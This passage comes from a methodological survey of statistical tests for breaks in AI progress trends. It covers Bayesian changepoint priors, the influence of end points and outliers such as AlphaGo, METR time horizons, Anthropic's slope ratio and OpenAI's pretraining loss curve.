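With the widest prior, the same data favour the straight line by 13 to 1, even though the searched p-value of about 0.04 would count as significant. This conflict is known as the Lindley paradox. The wide prior puts most of the kinked model's probability on changes in slope far larger than the data support. At 500 points a year, for example, the frontier would go from Gopher to Gemini 3 Pro in about five weeks. Such changes fit the data poorly, so they lower the kinked model's average likelihood.

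Lindeløv (2026), in *Regression with Multiple Change Points*, the manual for the R package mcp, gives a formula that makes the effect easy to see. The Savage-Dickey ratio is

Bayes factor for no change = posterior density at c = 0 / prior density at c = 0

Widening the prior from 10 to 500 divides its density at zero by 50. The posterior density at zero changes far less, because it depends mostly on the data, so the ratio of posterior to prior density rises steeply in favour of no change.

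A completely flat prior on c also raises the probability of a break before ChatGPT's release, from 7% to 11%, with most of the increase in early 2022. A kink that close to the edge of the series has only two or three models on one side, so almost any change in slope fits the data there, and a flat prior weights all of these changes equally.

The prior on the date can build in a conclusion more directly. Suppose an analyst is convinced that ChatGPT changed the trend and uses a normal prior centred on its launch date, 30 November 2022, with a standard deviation of three months. The probability that any kink came within six months of the launch is 95% before seeing the data and 93% afterwards. With a flat prior on the date, the posterior probability is 8%, so the 93% comes mainly from the analyst's prior and is not strong support for a ChatGPT effect. The Bayes factor for a kink under the analyst's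 prior is 0.75, which means the data slightly favour no kink.

A good report therefore gives the Bayes factor separately from the prior odds, so that readers can apply their own prior odds. It also shows the result for at least two plausible widths of the prior on the slope change, and for a flat date prior alongside any prior centred on an event. The ECI records can fairly be summarised as favouring a kink by about 3 to 1 under moderate priors, so a reader who began at 4 to 1 against a kink should still lean slightly against it. These figures assume independent residuals, which a record series does not have, so they probably overstate the evidence for a kink.

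### Methods for several breaks, live data and short series

Trying every date becomes slow when there are several breaks, because three breaks among 100 possible positions can fall in 161,700 ways. Carlin, Gelfand and Smith (1992) avoided this with Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown in turn from its distribution given the current values of the others. After thousands of rounds, the draws approximate the posterior. For one kink in a short series, Gibbs sampling should agree with the grid. It becomes useful when the analyst adds unknowns, such as a different amount of scatter on each side of the break. Wang and Zivot, in *A Time Series Model of Multiple Structural Changes*, use it for breaks in level, trend and variance together, which would suit a record series whose scatter shrinks as more developers compete.

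Barry and Hartigan (1993) give every position in the series the same small prior chance of a break, then use the data to estimate a probability for each, so the number of breaks need not be fixed in advance. Erdman and Emerson (2007) implemented the method in the software package *bcp* and applied it to 103 quarters of US real interest rates. They found changes in 1972, 1979 and 1981, and a less probable one in late 1982. A conventional search also found the 1982 break, but its output did not show that this break was less certain. The method assumes a constant average between breaks, so it would fit a steadily growing AI trend as a series of steps. To use it on AI data, an analyst would have to replace the constant averages with sloped lines.

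Chib (1998) models the series as moving through a fixed number of hidden stages, never returning to an earlier one, and compares different numbers of stages by how probable the data are under each. This suits the question that the 2024 compute analysis left open, whether the growth rate of the running top 10 changed again in 2022 after slowing around 2018. The method is a poor choice for 17 ECI records, because three stages would leave about six models in each.

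*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) updates the probability of a break each time a data point arrives. The method tracks the run length, which is the number of points since the last break. With each new point, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero, and a hazard rate sets the prior chance of a drop. Suppose the hazard rate is 5%, or one expected break every 20 models, and a new model's score is four times as probable after a break as on the old trend. The chance of a break rises to only 17%. A second equally surprising model raises it to about 50%.

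This is a sensible way to monitor a leaderboard, since one unusually strong release should rarely be enough to establish a new trend. But the hazard is another prior, and a series with one or two breaks has too few to estimate it well. Adams and MacKay's examples use much longer series, including 4,050 measurements from a well and three years of daily stock returns. Their basic version also assumes that the points between breaks vary around a constant level. *Bagel* (2026) is an online algorithm for linear models, which can include a trend.

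*A Bayesian Change Point Model for Historical Time Series Analysis* (Western and Kleykamp, 2004) is the closest match for short series with one break. Western and Kleykamp treat the break date as unknown, so the estimated slopes reflect uncertainty about the date, and they illustrate the model with wage growth in 18 rich countries from 1965 to 1992. That uncertainty matters in the ECI series, where moving the kink from 1 September 2023 to 12 September 2024 raises the later slope from 14.1 to 16.8 points a year.

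Lindeløv's mcp makes such models easy to fit, because the user writes just one formula for each segment: "0 + time" for a slope that joins the previous line, or "1 + time" for one that may jump. Its demonstration data contain one kink, where the two lines join, and one jump. The 95% interval for the date of the kink is about 16 time units wide, compared with about 1 for the jump. The kink's date is also harder to sample. Its 9,000 draws have an effective sample size of only 384, so users should check this figure before trusting the posterior.

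Users should also set their own priors. In version 0.3, the default prior on a slope was centred on zero, with a scale equal to a change of one standard deviation of the data over the whole period. For the ECI records, that scale is 4 points a year, while the fitted slopes are 8 and 15 points a year.

### Carrying measurement error into the trend

A hierarchical model separates a model's true ability from its measured score. In the simplest version,

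measured score = true ability + measurement error (standard deviation s)

true ability = trend at the release date + the model's own deviation (standard deviation τ)

When the analyst estimates both levels together, each model's estimated ability is a weighted average of its score and the trend, with a weight of τ² / (τ² + s²) on the score. With τ = 2 ECI points, that weight is 63% for OpenAI's o3 but about 6% for Gopher, whose interval is more than five times as wide. As with weighting by precision, noisy early scores have little influence on the slope, and the posterior for the change in slope widens to reflect how little is known about those years.

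Modelling the answers on individual tasks brings a larger benefit. Errors in different AI models' scores are correlated because all the models were tested on the same tasks. If a task is harder than expected for its length, it affects every model's horizon. A joint statistical model preserves these correlations, which are lost when an analyst copies a separate interval for each AI model from a table. However, a hierarchical model corrects for a record series' bias towards lucky scores only if it also includes the AI models that did not set records.

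### Bayesian reanalyses of METR's data

Jonas Moss built a joint model of this kind in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Each task's difficulty depends on the log of the human time plus a random term, and each AI model's ability follows a trend over time. Moss compared four trend shapes, from a straight line to a curve that levels off. Their scores for predicting left-out results were within about 6 points of each other, and within about 3 when Moss added METR's older data. Thousands of task attempts measure each model's ability fairly well, but the shape of the trend still depends on only a dozen or two AI models.

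The average forecast date for a one-month horizon is September 2028 with the linear trend and November 2027 with the quadratic. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at some date, but the posterior for that date barely differed from the prior, so a forecast of it from this model would reflect what the forecaster already believed.

Moss did not fit a kink, partly because the newer data start at about the time of the suspected bend. Korenblit did fit one, and used METR's records of individual human attempts to model the error in the task times. Although the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14 at the early-2024 kink, the kinked and straight trends fitted almost equally well. The kinked trend has a 64% weight in the mixture of trends that predicts best, but this is not the probability that a break occurred.

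A weakness of all this work is its reliance on human completion times, many of which are only estimates. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, recalled hearing that about 60% of a set of such estimates fell within a factor of 3 of the measured time. Moss treated the human times as known and warns that the resulting intervals are too narrow. Partly because these times are uncertain, Bayesian models can disagree widely about levels. Moss's figures for the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time were about a tenth of METR's, while Barry's were about twice METR's for recent models. Like other errors of level, this difference matters for a break test only if it changes over time.

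Ge and colleagues also used weak priors, with a standard deviation of 10 on every parameter. But they looked for the single best-fitting curve, so their result does not give a probability for a plateau.

When METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it had not yet explored Bayesian models thoroughly, but thought them fairly unlikely to move the estimates outside the published intervals. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that some estimates did move outside those intervals. They fitted a hierarchical model to 228 tasks and 26 AI models by maximum likelihood, without a full set of priors. They also found that repeated attempts at a task are far from independent. In 83% of cases, an AI model's attempts at a task all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent,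 so extra attempts add less information than independent ones would.

Nguyen and Fithian's main finding is that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small improvement can move a model's horizon across that whole range. METR's original horizons rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024, the period in which Korenblit's kink falls. In horizons corrected for this flat stretch in difficulty, steady improvement can look like a burst of progress. METR's published horizons are not corrected this way, because its method assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the log of human time. The published trend almost exactly matches Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of underlying ability, so the flat stretch probably did not cause the kink. An analyst who uses the corrected horizons should run the same break test on the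 ability estimates and be suspicious of a kink that appears only in the horizons.

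## Start dates, end dates and outliers

The tests described so far treat the data series as fixed, but an analyst has chosen its first and last models and any outliers to exclude. In a short series, each of these choices can change a slope as much as a real break would.

### Why the ends of a series matter most

The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the values:

b = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = (tᵢ − t̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

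Raising model i's value by δ changes the slope by wᵢδ. A model released at the average date has a weight of zero, so an error in its value does not affect the slope. The size of the weight grows in proportion to the distance from that date, so the first and last models have the most influence.

If five models are released a year apart and their compute grows 4x per year, their dates are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 years from the average. The squares of these add up to 10, so the last model has a weight of 2/10 = 0.2 in the fitted slope. If its compute estimate is three times the true value, which is the error Epoch allows in a "Confident" record, the estimate is 0.477 orders of magnitude too high. The slope then rises by 0.2 × 0.477 = 0.095, from 0.602 to 0.697, and growth appears to be 5x per year. The same error would give 6.9x with three models and 4.3x with nine. Splitting a series at a break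 shortens both pieces, so each slope is more sensitive to its end points. TasteVal's growth rate after December 2025 is so uncertain partly because it depends on a few of the newest models.

The same distances determine a point's leverage, the share of a change in its value that the fitted line follows:

hᵢ = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²

The last of five yearly models has a leverage of 0.6. If its value is three times too high, the line moves 60% of the way towards it and leaves a residual of a factor of 1.6. The same error in the middle model would leave a residual of a factor of 2.4 and would not change the slope. Checking for large residuals can therefore miss the outliers that change the slope most. A better measure is how far the slope moves when a point is left out, which is wᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), where wᵢ is the point's weight in the slope, eᵢ is its residual and hᵢ is its leverage.

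The weights follow a different pattern when the fitted line has a kink. With nine yearly values and a kink in the middle, the first and last values each have a weight of 0.23 in the estimated change of slope, while the value at the kink has a weight of −0.29. If the compute estimate for the model at the kink were ten times too low, the yearly growth factor would appear to rise 1.9-fold there even if the true trend were straight.

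### AlphaGo and the compute trend

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's very large game-playing systems, had this kind of influence on Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of compute. Both date from around 2017, near the middle of the series (2010 to May 2024) and close to its best-fitting kink. The table shows the running top 10 with and without them. The ranges are what Epoch's tables label as 90% intervals.

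| | With the AlphaGo systems | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, single straight line | 5.3x per year | 5.3x per year |
| Growth after the kink | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Date of the kink | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) |
| BIC, kink minus straight line | −37.9 | −20.9 |
| BIC, jump minus straight line | −44.2 | −19.2 |

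The two systems barely change the single straight line. They raise the level around 2018, which makes growth look faster before that date and slower after it. Including them lowers the slope after the kink by 0.10 orders of magnitude per year, about the difference between growing 4x and 5x a year. Over five years, compute would grow about 400-fold at the lower rate and 1,260-fold at the higher one.

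The evidence for a slowdown is strong with or without the two systems, since a lead of 21 BIC points is still very large. But including them makes the date look much more certain than it is. The interval for the date covers 13 months with them and almost three years without them. By BIC, a jump fits best when they are included, and a kink fits slightly better when they are not.

Epoch left these two models from one laboratory out of its preferred fit because they are not central examples of modern machine learning. Epoch wanted to know how quickly developers were scaling up ordinary training runs, and these models are a poor guide to that because most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data.

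The argument for keeping them is that the series measures training compute, and DeepMind did use that much. Epoch's reasons for excluding them included their effect on the trend, which they "single-handedly warp", but an analyst who accepts that reason can remove any model that spoils a preferred result. A rule based on the type of system would also have to exclude other game-playing systems, such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, whatever their effect on the trend. The distinction between game-playing systems and language models has also become less clear, because developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning to train language models.

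An analyst can avoid most of this dispute by writing down the exclusions before fitting anything. Each exclusion should rest on a property that someone could check without seeing the trend, such as "most of the compute went into simulation", and should apply to every model with that property. A useful check is whether the analyst would still exclude the model if it lay exactly on the trend line. If an outlier turns up only after the fit, the main result should include it, and the analyst should also report the fit without it. But if the outlier is a proven error, such as a misplaced decimal point, the analyst should correct it and say so.

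### METR's time horizons from 2019, 2023 and 2024

METR's best-known result is that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the original paper, METR also suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024, but based this on only six models. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three start dates, using both its original tasks and its enlarged set, Time Horizon 1.1.

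| First year in the fit | Original tasks | Growth per year | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 197 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 days | 4.6x | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 109 days | 10x | 89 days | 17x |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the 197-day figure comes from a hybrid series that keeps the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR noted that this series looks slightly less straight than the original.

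Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 more than halves the doubling time on the enlarged set, while every variation in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed it by less than 10%. An interval that covers uncertainty about the tasks therefore leaves out the choice of start date, which is a larger source of disagreement.

A break would make growth faster when measured from a later start date, but so would a growth rate that rises smoothly. The three windows also overlap, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence. Choosing the start date that gives the fastest growth amounts to searching for a break without any penalty for the search. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023, but none for the trend since 2024, which covers fewer models and a shorter period.

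In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. This doubling time can't be soundly compared with January's 89 days or with the 197 days, because both the tasks and the dates differ. The first comparison would suggest a slowdown and the second a speed-up of about 80%. To compare the old and new trends fairly, an analyst would fit the same models over the same dates on both sets of tasks.

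The end of METR's series depends partly on which models METR had time to test. METR says its results are not a complete record of the most capable models, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The newest points have some of the highest leverage in the series, so unreliable values do the most harm there.

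One reader of METR's data tested how much the date of the 2024 acceleration depends on individual models. The reader repeatedly removed a random 20% of the record-setting models and searched for the best kink in the rest. Half of the dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile ran from the start of 2023 to mid-May 2024. Removing a few models could move the break by more than a year, and almost always to an earlier date.

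Even that range is probably too narrow, because any two of the reduced series share most of their models and so give more similar results than independent datasets would. For a slope, the spread after removing 20% of the points is about half the true standard error (√(0.2/0.8) = 0.5). The estimated date of a kink varies less regularly than a slope, so the factor of two is only a rough guide there, but this test should not replace a confidence interval.

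### Anthropic's slope ratio

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic divided the slope of its own version of the ECI after a chosen break by the slope before it. The ratio was 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and about 4.3 with the break at Opus 4.6.

The larger figure comes from a later segment only about two months long. An error of one index point at either end of a line that short changes its slope by 6 points a year. A later analysis of Anthropic's index implies the old trend was about 15 points a year, so a one-point error would change the ratio by about 0.4.

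The choice of end date also introduces bias. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, so a record series in the card for an unusually strong model will end at an unusually high point. Opus 4.7 later landed near the old trend line. An analyst who had waited for it and kept every release in the series, not just the records, would have found a much weaker case for acceleration.

Anthropic did not attribute the bend to AI speeding up its research. A steeper index alone cannot show such a speedup, because better ideas from human researchers or larger training runs would also steepen it. In a note on a related measure, METR (2026) explained that an analyst has to estimate what human research and training compute contributed, and cited the Mythos Preview card as an example. METR added that such evidence always comes late, because the gains must first appear in a finished model.

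METR used the measure again in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which also drew on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4 ratio, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

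LessWrong user dprkay (2026) refitted METR's published graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, using other choices of model and shape. The user suspected that the Mythos models, a new and larger family, had brought a one-off jump as well as faster progress. Allowing for the jump lowered the ratio.

| Fit to Anthropic's index | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| April 2026, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
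| April 2026, break at Opus 4.6 | about 4.3 |
| November 2026, METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with the new slope starting ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview | 1.69 |

All of these ratios are above 1, which is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models improved faster, but the evidence for any particular ratio is much weaker. Leaving out the Mythos models does not remove the acceleration either. In dprkay's fit, it raises the recent slope from 27–29 to 34.8 points a year, probably because Mythos Preview has a high value early in the recent segment, which flattens the line. dprkay interprets the steeper slope as smaller models catching up with Mythos, which could not continue for long without them overtaking it.

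The exact ratio matters because Anthropic has a safety threshold close to it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. The index has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it cannot show on its own whether the true figure was above or below 2.

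The earlier period in the comparison also affects what the ratio means. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's about twofold in late 2025. Because each company led the field after its own speed-up, the frontier's overall pace did not double twice. Anthropic's adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI might then be enough to explain the later bend, without AI-assisted research. METR accepts that other factors probably mattered in late 2025, but tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

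In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd asked whether Mythos rose above the faster trend that began in 2024. This is a stricter baseline than a line fitted to all earlier years, which could lead an analyst to count the 2024 speed-up a second time and call it new.

### The bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss

An even larger ratio came from pretraining loss, a measure of the first stage of training. Also called log-perplexity, it measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

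*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight segments. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The first segment covers more than three years and the second about nine months. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model, which is sensible because the model has no release date yet and would have high leverage at the very end of the series.

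The ratio is so large partly because the earlier slope is close to zero. If that slope were 0.012 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 13, and if it were 0.032, the ratio would be 4.9. The difference between the slopes would only vary between 0.124 and 0.144, so it is the steadier number to report when the first slope is close to zero. METR gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

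The ratio would be misleading if the nearly flat stretch was a temporary stall. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The average rate across both fitted segments is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year since GPT-3.5. If gw is right, loss might return to falling at about that rate once OpenAI has caught up, in which case a forecast that extended the 0.156 would be far too optimistic.

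The data fit this account well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. But for the first nine months, catching up after a stall would look the same as a lasting acceleration, so we can only tell them apart with data from later models.

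Mowshowitz also lists possible problems with the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments a model predicts, and may not have corrected for the change. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so switching to them without a correction would raise the later models' loss and flatten the early segment. The test sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

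Other series only partly support the bend. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index bends at the same time. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which can raise benchmark scores while loss stays nearly constant. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling before then. OpenAI and Anthropic use different test data, so an analyst can compare the shapes of their loss curves but not the levels. The evidence best supports the narrow claim that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than in the preceding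 years.

### Five checks, in order

The invented series of nine yearly compute values can show what each check adds. With a kink placed at ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the growth rate rises 1.8-fold, from 3.8x to 6.7x per year.

The first step is to drop each point in turn, which shows whether the result depends on a single model. The rise is only 1.3-fold without the last value, from late 2026, and also 1.3-fold without the late-2022 value, which lies at the kink. Without the late-2023 value it is 2.2-fold. If one model has this much influence, the analyst should check its score, compute estimate and release date before doing anything else.

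The next check is to drop blocks of neighbouring points, because models released close together often share the same errors. Removing each pair of successive values in turn gives a rise of between 1.5-fold and 2.3-fold. In a real series, useful blocks include all the models from one quarter, one developer or one family. The Mythos models are one such family, and removing them one at a time would not show their combined effect.

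The next check varies both the start and end dates of the window. The table gives the rise in the growth rate at a November 2022 kink for each of nine windows.

| First value | Last value 2024 | Last value 2025 | Last value 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 2019 | 1.2-fold | 1.0-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 2020 | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |

An analyst could report no change or more than a doubling, depending on the window. Starting in 2020 gives the largest rise for every end date, because it drops two low early values and leaves a flatter line before the kink. Varying only the start date or only the end date would have hidden part of this range. Analysts should use only windows they could have defended in advance, and should report all the results rather than just their average, because the average of nine overlapping windows is no more reliable than the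 result from a single good one.

The next check is to refit the trend as of each past date, using only the models known by then and, if possible, the version of the database from that time. In late 2023, with one value after the launch, the invented series would have shown a 5.9-fold rise. A year later the estimate would have been 1.6-fold, then 1.3-fold, then 1.8-fold. The estimated size of a real, lasting kink should stabilise as data accumulate, while an apparent kink caused by one high value tends to shrink. Anthropic's ratio followed a similar sequence in 2026: it was as high as 4.3 in April, looked doubtful after Opus 4.7 and was back at 1.9 by November, when it was based on more models.

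A final check is to compare the ordinary fit with a robust one, which limits how far a few extreme points can pull the line. The Theil–Sen method calculates the slope between every pair of points and takes the median. The four values before the launch form six pairs, with slopes of 0.10, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 and 1.00, so the median is 0.65, or growth of 4.5x per year. For the five values from the launch onwards, the median is 0.825, or 6.7x. Ordinary regression through the same points gives 4.4x and 7.1x, so the two methods nearly agree.

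Suppose the 2026 value is ten times too high. Ordinary regression through the last five values would then give 11x per year instead of 7.1x. Theil–Sen would do only modestly better, giving 9.4x instead of 6.7x, because four of the ten pairs include the bad value. In a long series, Theil–Sen can tolerate errors in up to about 29% of the points, but with five points it can tolerate only one bad value.

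A robust fit can also hide a real trend break. If growth sped up a year ago, the newest models are a small minority above the old trend, and they will have little effect on a single Theil–Sen line fitted to the whole series. The analyst should therefore apply the method separately to each side of a proposed break. Another option is a kinked line that minimises absolute instead of squared residuals, though an extreme value at the end of a short segment can still shift it substantially. When the robust and ordinary slopes disagree, the analyst should identify the model responsible and report both slopes, because the calculation cannot show whether that model is an error or the start of a new trend.

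## Was there a break in 2022? Published results compared across choices

Changing one choice at a time understates how much a result can vary, because every analysis combines several choices. Suppose an analyst testing training compute for a break considers four rules for selecting frontier models, three start dates, two ways of handling outliers, and three break shapes (a kink, a jump, and a jump with a new slope). That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 possible analyses, or 144 if the analyst also tries a second break date.

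### Forking paths

If the trend were straight and the 72 tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁷², or 97.5%. The tests aren't independent, because they use many of the same AI models. Even if every pair of test statistics had a correlation of 0.8, the chance would be about one in three.

Even an honest analyst who runs only one test can raise the false-alarm rate by making choices that depend on the data. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths" in 2013. A p-value is valid only if the analyst would have made the same choices whatever the data looked like. But an analyst might see two outliers on the chart, find a good reason to drop them and then run the test. If the outliers had fallen elsewhere, the analyst might have found an equally good reason to keep them.

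### Specification grids

One remedy is to report the results of every reasonable set of choices. Sara Steegen and colleagues (2016) proposed a "multiverse analysis", which repeats a test on every reasonable version of the data. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2020) proposed a "specification curve", which sorts the results by size and shows which choices produced each one.

A row belongs in the grid if the analyst could defend it without knowing its result, it answers the same question as the other rows, and it isn't nearly a copy of one of them. The second condition excludes a trend through all notable models from a grid about the largest training runs. The third excludes a top 11 if the grid already has a top 10.

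The spread of results matters more than the average. If the high estimates all use one rule for choosing frontier models and the low ones all use another, the disagreement comes from the rule, and the analyst has to argue for one of the two rules. If the direction of the change differs between equally good rows, the data do not settle whether there was a break in 2022.

One unusual model can affect all 50 of the significant results (out of 72), so they are not 50 independent pieces of evidence for a break. Simonsohn and colleagues deal with this by running the whole grid of analyses on many artificial datasets that contain no effect, then counting how often these produce at least as many significant results as the real data. The analyses of artificial data overlap in the same way as the real ones, so the comparison accounts for the overlap.

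Of the published work, Epoch AI's April 2026 study comes closest to comparing AI trend fits across a full set of analytical choices. It fitted eight curves to four capability measures, each prepared in four ways. Almost all the data behind these 128 fits come from 2023 or later, so none of them can test for a break in 2022.

### Training compute

The next table lists published results on a possible break in the compute trend around 2022. Most come from Epoch AI's May 2024 study. The near-record row comes from Lohn's analysis of Epoch's data. The two rows that report only a straight-line fit come from a separate Epoch AI study and from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) page, updated on 5 November. Ranges in brackets are 90% intervals for the break date, and "none found" marks combinations for which no published result turned up.

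| Series | Frontier rule | Window | Shape | Break date | Direction | Support for a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | None | 2010 to May 2024 | Kink | Dec 2018 (Nov 2013 to Oct 2023) | Speed-up, to 5.6x | None: line ahead by 6 BIC points |
| Notable models | None | 2010 to May 2024 | Jump, new slope | Dec 2018 (Apr 2013 to Oct 2023) | Unclear, 4.6x afterwards | None: line ahead by 9 |
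| Notable models | None | Feb 2022 to May 2024 | Line for the recent period | Feb 2022, fixed | Unclear, 4.4x (1.5x to 11.8x) | None, but very low power |
| All models, without the AlphaGo systems | Top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | Kink | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016 to Aug 2019) | Slowdown, to 4.2x | Strong: kink ahead by 21 |
| All models | Near-record | Ends by 2023 | Kink | About 2017 | Slowdown | Strong: kink ahead by 32 |
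| Language models | None | June 2017 to May 2024 | Kink | Sept 2019 (June 2018 to Nov 2023) | Slowdown, to 6.5x | None: line ahead by 10 |
| Language models | None | June 2017 to May 2024 | Jump, new slope | Nov 2022 (Jan 2018 to Nov 2023) | Speed-up, to 71x | None: line ahead by 12 |
| Language models | Top 10 | June 2017 to May 2024 | Kink | June 2020 (Apr 2019 to Dec 2021) | Slowdown, to 5.0x | Strong: kink ahead by 15 |
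| Google DeepMind | Its own top 10 | July 2012 to May 2024 | Kink | Jan 2018 (July 2017 to May 2021) | Slowdown, to 3.5x | Mixed: kink ahead by 26, but line predicts better |
| All models | Top 10 | From 2018 | Line only | – | 4.2x throughout | Not tested |
| Language models | Top 5 | From 2020 | Line only | – | 5x throughout | Not tested |
| All models | Top 10 | Any | Kinks in 2018 and Nov 2022 | None found | – | – |
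| Language models | Top 10 | Any | Kink fixed at Nov 2022 | None found | – | – |
| All models | Records only | Any | Any break | None found | – | – |

Every well-supported break in the table is a slowdown, and none of their date intervals includes November 2022. Four of the intervals for searched break dates include that month, but in all four rows the straight line scored better. Those four intervals are 5 to 10.5 years long, so they include almost any event of the period.

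The results differ most clearly by the rule used to select models. When the series includes every notable model, no trend with a break outperforms a straight line, while series limited to the largest models show a slowdown. The nine rows are far from independent, because they all use versions of Epoch's database and the breaks around 2018 depend on many of the same training runs.

The table is also weakest where the question is most specific, because none of its searches allowed a second break in 2022.

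### Capability

The first and last results in the next table come from Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis of both the ECI and METR's time horizon. The other search for a break in the time horizon comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*. The remaining results come from Epoch's April 2026 study.

| Series | Frontier rule | Window | Shape | Break date | Direction | Support for a break |
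|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Records | Dec 2021 to Dec 2025 | Kink | Apr 2024 (Mar 2023 to Aug 2024) | Speed-up, 1.9-fold | Borderline |
| ECI, time horizon and mathematics index | Records, named releases and two daily versions | Mostly 2023 to Apr 2026 | Separate lines for reasoning models | Sept 2024, set by the first reasoning models | Speed-up, 2- to 3-fold | Good, but other accelerating curves do almost as well |
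| WeirdML V2 index | The same four | About 2023 to Apr 2026 | Straight line | – | No change | None, but low power |
| Time horizon | Records | From 2019 | Kink | Late Apr 2024 (start of 2023 to mid-May 2024, after dropping models at random) | Speed-up | BIC favours the kink |
| Time horizon | Records | From 2019 | Kink | Oct 2024 | Speed-up, 1.4-fold | No score published |
| Any of these | Any | Any | Kink fixed at Nov 2022 | None found | – | – |

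The capability breaks all fall in 2024, but these series could hardly have shown one in 2022. Four of the 17 ECI records predate ChatGPT, and they span only 97 days, ending in March 2022. The next record, GPT-4, came 364 days later, and Claude 3 Opus followed 352 days after that. GPT-4 is therefore the only record set during a period of nearly two years around ChatGPT's launch.

A line through the four early records rises by 45 points a year, three times as fast as the ECI has risen since 2024. The 95% interval runs from −10 to +100 points a year. The first two records, Gopher and GLaM, came out five days apart and differ by five points, which would be a rate of 364 points a year.

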